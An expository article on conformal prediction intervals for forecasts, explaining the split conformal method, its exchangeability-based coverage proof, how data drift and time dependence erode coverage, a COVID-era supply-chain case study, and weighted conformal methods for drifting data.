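# Conformal Prediction for AI Forecasts When the Data Drift

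## What does conformal prediction promise, and on what condition?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a range of outcomes around a forecast. It sets the width of the range from the model's errors on past cases, and the range contains the true outcome at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The model can be anything from a straight-line fit to a large neural network, and its errors need not follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers have widely adopted it over the past decade or so. The guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the past cases closely enough that the order in which they came carries no information, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Forecasters often cannot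 meet this condition because the world changes between when they collect the errors and when they use them.

### From one number to a range

Suppose a model forecasts that tomorrow's peak electricity demand will be 1,200 megawatts. A grid operator deciding how much spare generation to keep ready also needs to know how far off the forecast might be. A small reserve is enough if the model usually misses by 20 megawatts, but if it misses by 200 every few weeks, an operator who relies on the forecast alone will eventually have to cut power to some customers. The uncertainty can be stated as a probability (a 70% chance that demand will exceed 1,170 megawatts) or a prediction interval (demand will lie between 1,104 and 1,296 megawatts). When the outcome is a category, such as the winner of an election, the interval is replaced by a prediction set, a list of the candidates who might plausibly win.

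Probabilities and sets have different standards of correctness. Stated probabilities show good calibration if they agree with observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For sets the standard is coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome. The user asks for a target coverage, written 1 − α, where α is the permitted rate of misses; α = 0.1 means 90%. Conformal prediction deals in coverage. (It does use something called a calibration set, but the phrase refers to the past cases that fix the width of the interval, and a user can have one without having a single calibrated probability.)

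A forecaster can meet either standard and still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an equivalent example for prediction sets. A method that returns every possible value with probability 90%, and an empty set with probability 10%, has exactly 90% coverage without using the data. Sets therefore need to be small as well as have the right coverage. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) aims for both valid coverage without strong assumptions and intervals that are as short as possible at each point. Conformal prediction guarantees only the coverage. Whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful depends mostly on how good the model is.

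The guarantee also averages over cases. Write X for what the forecaster knows beforehand (temperature, day of the week), Y for the outcome and C(X) for the prediction set. The promise is then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

which is marginal coverage, coverage over all cases, easy and hard together. Conditional coverage is the stronger demand that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x, so that stormy days get their 90% just as calm days do. The difference can be large. If four days in five are calm and the intervals cover 97% of those, then coverage on the stormy days can be as low as 62% while the overall figure is still 90%, and the stormy days are presumably the ones the operator was worried about. No method can promise exact conditional coverage for every x without further assumptions, unless its sets are so large as to be worthless.

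### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Most practitioners use split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It goes like this.

1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set of n cases, and fit the model on the training set alone.
2. For each case in the calibration set, compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the outcome fits the model's prediction. The usual choice is the absolute error, |outcome − prediction|.
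3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this score q.
4. For the new case, compute the model's prediction and report the interval from prediction − q to prediction + q.

The data are split because models overfit. A model's errors tend to be smaller on its training data than on new cases, so an interval built from the training errors would be too narrow.

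Suppose the grid operator has 19 held-out days with these (invented) absolute errors in megawatts, sorted from smallest to largest: 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 24, 28, 31, 35, 40, 46, 52, 59, 67, 78, 96, 150. For a 90% target, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18. The 18th smallest error is 96, so a forecast of 1,200 megawatts becomes an interval from 1,104 to 1,296. The interval would be the same if the largest error were 1,500 instead of 150.

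Now suppose the operator has only 8 past errors. Then k = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth error, so the method sets q to infinity and returns an interval that contains every number. None of the 8 past errors is large enough to guarantee 90% coverage. The new error has a one-in-nine chance of being the largest of the nine, so an interval as wide as the largest past error covers the outcome only 8/9 of the time, or 88.9%. A 90% target needs at least 9 past errors. In general, the minimum is (1 − α)/α, which is 19 errors for 95% and 99 for 99%.

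The n + 1 in the formula matters for the same reason. With 10 past errors, a user might reasonably pick the ninth smallest, since nine of the ten are no larger. The resulting interval would cover a new case with probability 9/11, about 82%. The formula uses the tenth, which raises the probability to 10/11, about 91%. With thousands of past errors, the correction makes little difference.

### Why the guarantee holds

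The proof is a short argument about ranks. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores in the calibration set and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case, which can't be computed until the outcome is known. We assume for now that no two scores are equal and that k is at most n. If k is greater than n, the interval is infinite and always contains the outcome.

1. The interval contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This follows from how step 4 builds it.
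2. Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q exactly when the new score ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1 scores, counting up from the smallest. If the new score exceeds q, at least k old scores lie below it, so its rank is k + 1 or more. If it does not exceed q, at most k − 1 old scores lie below it.
3. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. *This line uses exchangeability, and it is the only one that does.*
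4. So the probability of a rank of k or lower is k/(n + 1), and because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, that is at least 1 − α.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain line 3 by imagining all n + 1 cases in a bag, which keeps their values but loses their order. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any item in the bag. In the operator's example, the bag holds 20 scores, and the interval misses only if tomorrow's score is one of the two largest, which has a 2 in 20 chance.

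Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method does not meet its guarantee by making intervals needlessly wide. A poor model gets wide intervals because its errors are large.

Once the model is trained, line 3 concerns only the calibration cases and the new case, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that these need only be exchangeable given the training data. The operator could use a ten-year-old model and still get valid intervals, though probably wide ones, as long as the errors in the calibration set are like those the model will make tomorrow. If the calibration errors are out of date, the intervals can lose their validity even when the model is new.

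*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) treats the procedure as a permutation test, which compares the data in their actual order with the same data in every other order. For each candidate outcome y, the procedure adds the new case to the past cases as though y had happened, then tests whether the whole sequence could be exchangeable. The prediction set contains every y that the test does not reject. The 10% miss rate is the rate at which the test rejects a true hypothesis. When the data drift, the hypothesis is false even for the outcome that occurs, so the theory of the test no longer limits how often that outcome falls outside the set.

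Tibshirani and colleagues also point out that the probability in the guarantee is taken over everything random, including the calibration cases. An operator with one particular list of 19 errors is therefore not assured of 90% coverage on the days ahead. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the cases are independent draws from a single distribution (a stronger condition than exchangeability) and the scores have no ties, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). For 19 errors, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in twelve gives true coverage under 80%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation drops to just under one point. The theorem holds even for a tiny calibration set, but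 a user who has only one set would want at least a few hundred cases.

### Intervals whose width varies

In the example q is one number, so the interval is 192 megawatts wide every day, calm or stormy. The proof doesn't require a constant width, because step 2 works with any score, provided the user fixes the scoring rule before looking at the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in applying the method.

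Romano and colleagues build a score from quantile regression, a technique that estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome where ordinary regression estimates its average. For a 90% target they fit two such models on the training set, one for the 5th percentile, lo(x), and one for the 95th, hi(x). The range from lo(x) to hi(x) already widens on days when demand is hard to predict. On its own it has no guarantee in finite samples, and in their experiments the raw ranges from neural networks could fall well short of the target. So they score each calibration case by

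s(x, y) = max{lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)},

which is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, or a negative number if it falls inside. Step 3 goes through as before, and the interval becomes lo(x) − q to hi(x) + q.

Suppose the raw range for a mild day is 1,150 to 1,240. An outcome of 1,255 scores 15, and an outcome of 1,200 scores −40. If q is 12, the mild day's interval is 1,138 to 1,252. A stormy day's raw range of 1,050 to 1,400 becomes 1,038 to 1,412. A negative q would make both intervals narrower than their raw ranges.

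Quantile-based intervals can be considerably shorter than standard split intervals. On one simulated dataset, Romano and colleagues found that the standard intervals all had length 2.91 while the quantile-based ones averaged 1.99, with coverage of about 91% for both. They had simulated noise that varied strongly with the input, which suits their method, but they also report shorter intervals than competing methods across eleven other datasets. The formal guarantee is still marginal, so although coverage on the stormy days will probably be better than with a fixed width, the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular coverage on those days.

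When the outcome is a category, a common score is the negative of the probability that the model assigns to it. The prediction set then contains every category whose probability meets a threshold computed from the calibration cases. The set still has its marginal coverage even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though it may have to include many categories.

Full conformal prediction uses every case for both fitting and calibration instead of splitting the data. For each possible outcome y, it adds the new case to the past cases as though y had happened, refits the model on all of them, and keeps y in the prediction set unless the new case's score ranks among the largest. The drawback is that it requires a separate refit for each possible outcome.

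The refitting version is the older of the two. It appeared in *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) wanted to measure confidence in a single prediction by a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary resting on a few critical cases, the support vectors. They gave the new case each label in turn and checked whether it became a support vector. If it did, and only 5% of all the cases were support vectors, then under a random ordering that label could be correct only if a one-in-twenty coincidence had occurred, so they had 95% confidence in the other label. They tested this on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data, with 800 training digits and 100 test digits. Their algorithm made 5 mistakes and the ordinary machine made 1, which they took as a sign that optimizing confidence and optimizing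 accuracy are partly different goals. They then attached their confidence measure to the ordinary machine's predictions. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the mature theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

### Exchangeability, and how forecasting data break it

The 1998 paper assumed that all cases were independent draws from one distribution, but line 3 of the proof requires only a weaker condition, exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering the cases does not change their joint probability distribution. This means that if the values are known but their dates are not, every order is equally likely.

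Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases can depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a small example with two values, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two positions leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. But if the first value is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4 rather than 1/2, so the values are not independent. Cards drawn from a pack without replacement are also exchangeable but not independent. Independent values, in turn, are not always exchangeable. A model's daily errors might be independent but grow a little every month, which makes the most recent error more likely than the rest to be the largest.

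Forecasting data can fail the condition in several ways, and the names for them come from the question of which part of the distribution changed. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and any of these pieces can move.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while the relation P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. For the grid operator, it might be a summer with many more days above 35 degrees but the same demand at any given temperature. Coverage can still fall. If the model makes larger errors on hot days and the calibration set contains few of them, q is too small for that summer.

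Under label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(Y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, suppose a clinic predicts from symptoms which patients have influenza. In an epidemic, influenza becomes much more common, but influenza patients have the same symptoms as before. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how well model architectures perform over time, uses the term for any change in P(Y), whereas Angelopoulos and colleagues also require P(X | Y) to stay fixed, because their correction for label shift depends on it.

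The relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), can also change. As households install solar panels, they draw less power from the grid on a sunny afternoon at 25 degrees than they did on a similar afternoon three years earlier. Many writers call this concept drift, but *CaDrift* (2026) uses that term for every kind of drift and calls a changed relation "real" concept drift. This may be the hardest of these changes to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025), because P(Y | X) is what a predictive model tries to estimate.

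Any of these can happen quickly or slowly. *CaDrift* distinguishes abrupt change, which happens in a single time step, from incremental change, which moves slightly at every step, and gradual change, in which cases from the old and new conditions arrive mixed together for a while. A lockdown that empties a city's offices overnight is an abrupt change. The next morning, every score in the calibration set predates the lockdown, and adding more past data does not help. Old conditions can also return, as *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) notes of the seasons. For an operator in July, errors from last July may well be a better guide than errors from April.

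Dependence over time breaks exchangeability even if nothing drifts. Suppose the model's errors have the same distribution in every week of the year but large errors come in runs, because a heat wave that causes a large error on Monday usually lasts into Tuesday. Exchangeability allows correlation between days only if it is the same for every pair, and here neighbouring days are more alike than distant ones. After a large error on Monday, Tuesday's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank. The misses may still average about 10% over a year, but they would occur in clusters.

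Some drift does no harm, because line 3 concerns the scores, not the raw data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) observe in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that a high-dimensional input can change a great deal while the errors barely change, for instance when the drift is in features that the model ignores. A change in the inputs therefore does not by itself show that the intervals have failed.

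A user can easily hide drift by mistake by shuffling a historical record before dividing it into calibration and test cases. Shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable, so the test will show coverage near a 90% target even if the last year of data looked nothing like the first. Only a test that calibrates on earlier cases and checks later ones can reveal that drift has reduced coverage. When Barber and colleagues applied standard conformal prediction to a record of Australian electricity use, with a target of 90%, coverage fell far below the target and stayed there for a substantial stretch of time.

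## How much coverage is lost when the data drift?

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the grid operator's forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 58 megawatts, and the calibration set is large enough that sampling error in q is negligible. A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so the operator again gets an interval of 96 megawatts on either side of the forecast. Then demand becomes more erratic and the standard deviation of the errors doubles. The old interval now reaches only 0.82 standard deviations on either side, so it covers actual demand just 59% of the time and misses about four times in ten instead of one. The coverage gap, which is the target coverage minus the coverage achieved, is 31 percentage points.

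With a 99% target, the same doubling would reduce coverage to 80%. This loss is smaller, at 19 points, but misses are now twenty times as common as the operator allowed. Barber and colleagues note more generally that when α is very small, even a modest loss in points can multiply the error rate. If the standard deviation halves instead, the 90% interval covers 99.9% of outcomes and is twice as wide as it needs to be. Drift can raise or lower coverage, and without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance which it will do.

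### Total variation distance

The example is easy because we know both distributions. To limit the loss for any kind of change, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions P and Q assign to any event A:

d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same values. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart.

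For the operator, the old and new distributions differ most in the probability that the error is below 79 megawatts. That probability fell from 82.6% to 50.3%, so the distance between the distributions is 0.32. Coverage is the probability of a similar event, that the error is at most 96 megawatts, and it fell by 0.31. No event's probability can change by more than the distance, so the operator lost almost as much coverage as is possible at this distance.

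The same reasoning gives a general limit on the coverage gap. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is an independent draw from another, the gap is at most the distance between the two distributions. This is the equal-weight case of a theorem by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that Barber and Tibshirani rederive. The limit requires all the calibration cases to share one distribution, but when the data drift, they have usually been drifting during the calibration period too.

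### A bound for any sequence

Barber and colleagues proved a bound that assumes nothing about how the cases are distributed or how they depend on one another. Write S for the whole sequence of scores in time order, with the new case's score last, and Sⁱ for the same sequence after the new score and the i-th score have swapped places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

coverage gap ≤ [d(S, S¹) + d(S, S²) + … + d(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1).

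The right-hand side is essentially the average distance between the sequence and its swapped versions. Under exchangeability a swap changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns. (The paper's full theorem lets some past cases count for more than others, which is the subject of the next section.)

The proof adapts the earlier argument about ranks. Assume again that no two scores are equal.

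1. Call a position in the sequence strange if its score is among the largest α(n + 1) scores, rounding that number down. At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 positions can be strange.
2. The interval misses exactly when the last position is strange.
3. Swap the last score with the i-th. The list contains the same numbers as before, so the new case's score is still strange or still not, but it now sits in position i. The probability of a miss therefore equals the probability that position i is strange in Sⁱ.
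4. By the definition of total variation distance, that probability exceeds the probability that position i is strange in S by at most d(S, Sⁱ).
5. Average over all the positions. Since at most α(n + 1) positions of S are strange, the average probability of strangeness in S is at most α. The miss rate is therefore at most α plus the average distance.

Step 4 replaces the line in the original proof that used exchangeability to show that every position is equally likely to be strange. The probabilities can now differ between positions, but the distances limit how much.

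To apply the bound to the doubled errors, we need the swap distance. Barber and colleagues show that for independent cases it is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases. A swap disturbs two positions, and 2d − d² is the chance of at least one mismatch if each position independently has a mismatch with probability d. For d = 0.32, this gives 0.54. The bound therefore allows coverage to fall by 54 points, to 36%, while the actual loss is 31 points.

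Some of the slack comes from the formula 2d − d², which overstates the swap distance. For these two normal distributions the exact distance is 0.41, which would permit a loss of 41 points. The rest arises because the bound must hold for every event that can be defined on the whole sequence, and coverage is only one of them.

The bound is too loose for the operator to predict tomorrow's coverage from it. The operator could not compute it anyway, since the distances depend on a distribution that has only just appeared. Its first use is to show that small violations of exchangeability, as measured by these distances, can cause only small losses of coverage. This helps to explain why conformal prediction often works on real data that are not quite exchangeable.

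If the cases are independent and each step back in time adds at most ε to the distance from the present, the equal-weight bound on lost coverage is εn for n calibration cases. With ε = 0.0002, coverage can fall by at most 2 percentage points with 100 cases and at most 20 with 1,000. A larger calibration set makes q more stable, which is always useful without drift. But the extra cases are older, so when the data drift they may pull q towards an outdated value.

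Drift can be easy to detect and still cause little loss of coverage. In an example adapted from Barber and colleagues, the chance of heads in a long series of coin tosses alternates between 49% and 51%. Given enough tosses, a statistician could be practically certain that the series is not exchangeable. Under the bound, the coverage gap is still at most 4 percentage points however long the series runs, because swapping any two tosses barely changes the distribution of the series.

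### Which changes do the damage

The bound uses distances between sequences of scores. Replacing the scores with the raw data also gives a valid bound, but a weaker one. Each distance is a maximum over events, and every event about the scores is also an event about the data, so using the data can only increase the distance.

The swap distance can be much smaller between sequences of errors than between sequences of raw data. Barber and colleagues analyse a linear model whose inputs follow a time series, so each input resembles the one before it, while the noise in the outcome is independent and stable. As the record grows, the swap distance between error sequences shrinks towards zero, while the distance between raw sequences stays well above zero.

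In their experiments on real data, the losses were moderate to large. On the Australian electricity record, standard conformal prediction averaged 85.2% coverage against a 90% target. When they shuffled the same record, it averaged 89.9%. Most of the loss fell in the middle of the period, when the power transferred between two states, which they were forecasting, became noisier. Coverage recovered when the noise subsided.

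They also forecast the change in each US county's Democratic vote from 2016 to 2020, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as past cases and the other 1,957 as new ones. Coverage fell to 74.3%. The experiment splits counties by place rather than time, but counties that report early on election night can differ from those that report late in the same way.

### Dependence without drift

Runs of large errors, like those in a heat wave, do less harm than drift if the series is stationary, meaning that stretches of the same length have the same distribution whenever they occur. The overall distribution of the errors then stays the same, so q still estimates the right value. Dependence only makes q less precise, since ten errors from one heat wave carry less information than ten from separate weeks.

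The loss is small when a series' dependence on its past fades quickly enough, a property called β-mixing. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary split conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee up to a penalty with two parts. The first depends on how far the share of calibration scores below a threshold is likely to differ from its true probability, and the second on how much the test case still depends on the training data. Both are small under β-mixing, and a larger calibration set reduces the first.

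In a simulation with 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, each value in the series was λ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99 and didn't fall substantially until λ reached 0.999. A shock takes about 69 steps to fade by half when λ is 0.99, and about 690 when it is 0.999. Because 690 steps is longer than the whole calibration set, a stationary series looks much like a drifting one in that window.

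Their tests on real data also went well. They forecast two-week average temperatures at 7,512 points around the globe from the average for the same date over the previous thirty years, and the intervals covered 90.9% of outcomes. For minute-by-minute prices of the euro, Brent crude oil and the S&P 500 in 2021, coverage over the year was above 89.5% for all three. The financial test was easy, though, because the calibration set was always the latest 500 minutes and had little time to go out of date. Coverage for crude oil in volatile periods was 87.1%, rising to 89.3% with 5,000 calibration cases.

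When the series also drifts, their theorem has an additional term, the total variation distance between the new case and a calibration case picked at random. The losses from dependence and drift add up. A longer calibration period reduces the loss from dependence, but it leaves the drift term unchanged or increases it.

The swap bound works poorly for dependent series. If each day resembles the day before, swapping today's value with one from March leaves two values that don't fit their neighbours, which makes the swapped sequence easy to tell from the original. The bound can therefore be large even when nothing has drifted. Barber and Pananjady (2025) avoid this in *Predictive inference for time series* by moving whole runs of cases and deleting a stretch between them.

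Barber and Pananjady bound the coverage gap with an average of what they call switch coefficients, taken over different run lengths. Each coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of two versions of a series, both with a block of middle values deleted. For a series of ten values, one version could be values 1 and 2 followed by 8, 9 and 10, and the other 9 and 10 followed by 1, 2 and 3. Each version is then a run of two consecutive values followed by a run of three. In a stationary series, runs of the same length have the same distribution, and if the dependence between values fades quickly over time, the two runs in each version are nearly independent. The two versions then have nearly the same distribution, so the switch coefficient is small.

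The resulting bound is much tighter. In their simulation, each error was a sum of t + 1 consecutive random draws, so errors more than t steps apart were independent. The loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to t/n. Their theory confirms this rate, whereas the analysis by Oliveira and colleagues gives a loss of the order of the square root of t/n. For t = 10 and n = 1,000, leaving constants aside, the loss is 1 percentage point instead of 10. The result also covers models that use recent outcomes as inputs, as most time-series models do, and the bound is sharp for stationary β-mixing series. *Leave a Window Out* (2026) studies the same problem for the jackknife, a method that refits the model with cases left out, so it needs no separate calibration set.

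Barber and Pananjady's results explain why a forecaster can often ignore dependence, given a long enough record. They offer no such comfort about drift.

### Eight tasks in the same pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used COVID-19 as a natural experiment. In each of eight tasks, a model predicts one field of a sales record from a supply-chain benchmark, such as the payment terms or the supplying plant. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, on records from before February 2020. The first half of the records for February to July 2020 was used for calibration, the second half gave a baseline for coverage, and the records after July 2020 were the test set. Lee set a 90% coverage target and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. Even the smallest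 calibration set had 35,737 cases, so small samples can't explain the results.

| Field to predict | Classes | Baseline coverage (%) | Test coverage (%) | Drop (points) | Top feature's share of importance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 54.2 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 47.3 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 18.5 | 48.8 |
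| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 11.3 | 28.9 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 42.6 |

Coverage losses on the eight tasks ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points, even though all the tasks covered the same months of the pandemic. A placebo run on records from 2018 and 2019 produced drops of at most 2 points, although its training period was shorter. The averages also conceal large differences between random seeds. On the shipping-point task, the median test coverage over the 50 seeds was 89.9%, but a minority of very bad runs pulled the mean down to 72.7%. On the sales-group task, the median was 0.5%.

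Lee then tried three standard shift detectors, which check whether old and new data differ. All three flagged all eight tasks, and their readings were almost unrelated to the coverage lost, with rank correlations of 0.19 or less. For one detector, the population stability index, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, although the conventional alarm level is 0.1. As with the alternating coin, an obvious shift in real data can be harmless.

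Even a shift in the scores can leave coverage almost unchanged. In the one run for which Lee compared score distributions, the calibration and test scores for the sales office were almost completely separated, with a gap of 0.994 out of a possible 1 between their cumulative distributions. Total variation distance is at least as large as that gap, so the bounds above allowed a loss of nearly all coverage, but the average loss over the 50 runs was 0.1 points. Coverage depends only on the share of new scores above q, and scores can move a long way without crossing q.

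Coverage tended to fall more when a model relied heavily on a single feature. Lee measured this reliance with SHAP values, which divide the credit for each prediction among the inputs, and computed the top feature's share of the total before looking at any test data. Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between that share and the drop in coverage was 0.83. A threshold of 40% flags five tasks, including all four that lost more than 15 points and one false alarm, the sales office.

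The proposed explanation is that a model which depends on one feature has no other feature to rely on when that one takes unfamiliar values. For the shipping condition and the sales group, the main feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the test data. That can't be the whole explanation, since new orders presumably had new numbers in 2019 too, and coverage barely changed then. Lee attributes the sales office's steadier coverage to a stable feature, the sales organization code, which had an overlap of 61%. But another table in the paper lists the same code as having no overlap between the two periods.

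In the three worst tasks, the models became more confident as coverage collapsed, so their prediction sets shrank. A user who took small sets as a sign that the model was working well would have been wrongly reassured. Lee describes these models as confidently wrong, yet also reports that accuracy on the shipping condition rose by 11.9 points. The choice of score may explain part of this discrepancy. The score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one, so a correct label with 98% probability scores 0.98. If q is below 0.98, the set excludes the right answer because the model gives it too high a probability.

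Adaptive conformal inference, an online method that widens its sets after each miss, recovered 47 to 72 points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but its sets for the sales group grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 classes. Lee judged only the shipping-condition sets, which held about 14 of 45 classes, to be still usable. In a smaller set of runs, a score that penalizes long lists of classes cut the sales group's coverage drop from 73.5 to 10.4 points, with sets that averaged 232 classes, but it did not help with the shipping condition. Quarterly retraining gained 19 points on the shipping condition in a single run and almost nothing on the sales group.

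The size of the loss also depended on the type of model. With CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program, coverage fell by 1.1 points instead of 71.6 for the shipping condition, but by 61.8 points instead of 18.5 for the shipping point. Lee ran the alternative tree models with only one seed, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the records and the pandemic were the same for both models, which is strong evidence that the inputs alone do not determine how much coverage is lost.

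The feature-share diagnostic may be less reliable than the table suggests. Eight tasks from one dataset are a small sample, and Lee set the 40% threshold after seeing how those tasks' feature shares were distributed. Tasks with more classes also tended to lose more coverage, and the eight tasks don't allow a statistical separation of the effects of class count and feature share. Adding eight outside datasets gave a rank correlation of 0.85 over all sixteen, but four of the eight were controls with no real shift. Among the other four, coverage failed catastrophically only on a forest-cover dataset, which the diagnostic flagged. The diagnostic missed a network-intrusion dataset that lost 16 points on average and up to 73.5 in a single run. For random forests and neural networks the correlation was weak, and two of the neural networks lost more than 60 points with no dominant feature.

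## Can past data be weighted to resemble the present?

In ordinary split conformal prediction, an error from last year influences tomorrow's interval as much as an error from yesterday. If the grid operator's data drift, it makes sense to give recent errors more weight. Barber and colleagues do this with weights that the user fixes before seeing the data. The intervals keep their full coverage guarantee if the data are exchangeable, and well-chosen weights limit the loss of coverage if the data drift.

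### The weighted quantile

The user gives each past case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases that probably resemble the new one. The new case itself has a weight of 1. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares that add up to 1:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

To find q, the method sorts the past errors and adds up their shares, starting with the smallest error. It sets q to the error at which the running total first reaches 1 − α. The total excludes the new case's share because the method treats that case's unknown error as infinite. If every weight is 1, every share is 1/(n + 1), and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

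For drifting data, a natural choice is wᵢ = ρ^(n+1−i), where ρ is slightly below 1. Yesterday's error then has weight ρ, the error from the day before has weight ρ², and so on. With ρ = 0.95 and a long record, tomorrow's error has 5% of the total weight, yesterday's has 4.75%, and the error from 30 days ago has about 1.1%. A 90% interval can leave out errors that carry up to 10% of the weight, and tomorrow's unknown error already accounts for half of that. The remaining 5% is enough to leave out yesterday's error alone, or about four errors from a month ago.

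The bound from the previous section now uses the shares in place of a plain average:

coverage gap ≤ w̃₁ d(S, S¹) + w̃₂ d(S, S²) + … + w̃ₙ d(S, Sⁿ).

The proof is almost the same, except that the strange positions now have a total share of at most α and the last step averages over positions by share. The proof also requires that no past case outweigh the new one. After a swap, the old score has the last position's weight of 1 and the new score has the smaller weight wᵢ. The calculation of q put that weight of 1 on an infinite error, so the swap can only lower the weighted quantile, and a score that exceeded q still counts as strange.

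### Steady drift and sudden breaks

Suppose again that the cases are independent and drift by at most ε per step. A case that is j steps old is then at most jε away from the present, and swapping it with the new case changes the distribution of the sequence by at most 2jε. Putting this into the bound gives

coverage gap ≤ 2ε × (ρ + 2ρ² + … + nρⁿ) / (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ).

The fraction is the average age of the cases, weighted by their shares. It equals ρ/(1 − ρ) for an infinitely long record and is smaller for a shorter one, so the coverage gap is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With equal weights and ε = 0.0002, the bound was 20 percentage points for 1,000 cases and grew with the record. With ρ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 4 points for a record of any length.

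Now suppose that the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since. The k latest cases have the same distribution as the new one and add nothing to the bound. An older case may be completely different, but no distance exceeds 1, so it adds at most its own share. The gap is therefore at most the total share of the cases from before the break:

(ρ^(k+1) + … + ρⁿ) / (1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ) ≤ ρ^k.

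With ρ = 0.99, this bound on the loss is 100 points immediately after the break, because none of the past errors come from the new distribution. It falls to 37 points after 100 steps and to 5 points after 300.

### How fast should the weights decay?

Both bounds improve as ρ gets smaller, but the intervals get wider. In a long record, the new case's share of the weight is just over 1 − ρ, so the past errors' shares can add up to 1 − α only if 1 − ρ is below α. A 90% target therefore needs ρ above 0.9, and a 99% target needs ρ above 0.99. At or below that limit, the interval contains every number. The intervals start to widen well before ρ falls to the limit, because q has to cover a fraction (1 − α)/ρ of the past errors' weight. For a 90% target, that fraction is 90.9% when ρ is 0.99 and 97.8% when ρ is 0.92.

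Unequal weights also make q less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, for which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the rule of thumb

n̂ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

A hundred equal weights give an effective sample size of 100. If one weight is much larger than all the others combined, the effective sample size is close to 1. If the weights in a long record shrink by a factor of ρ with each step back in time, it is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, the operator has the equivalent of about 199 equally weighted errors, even if the record holds a million.

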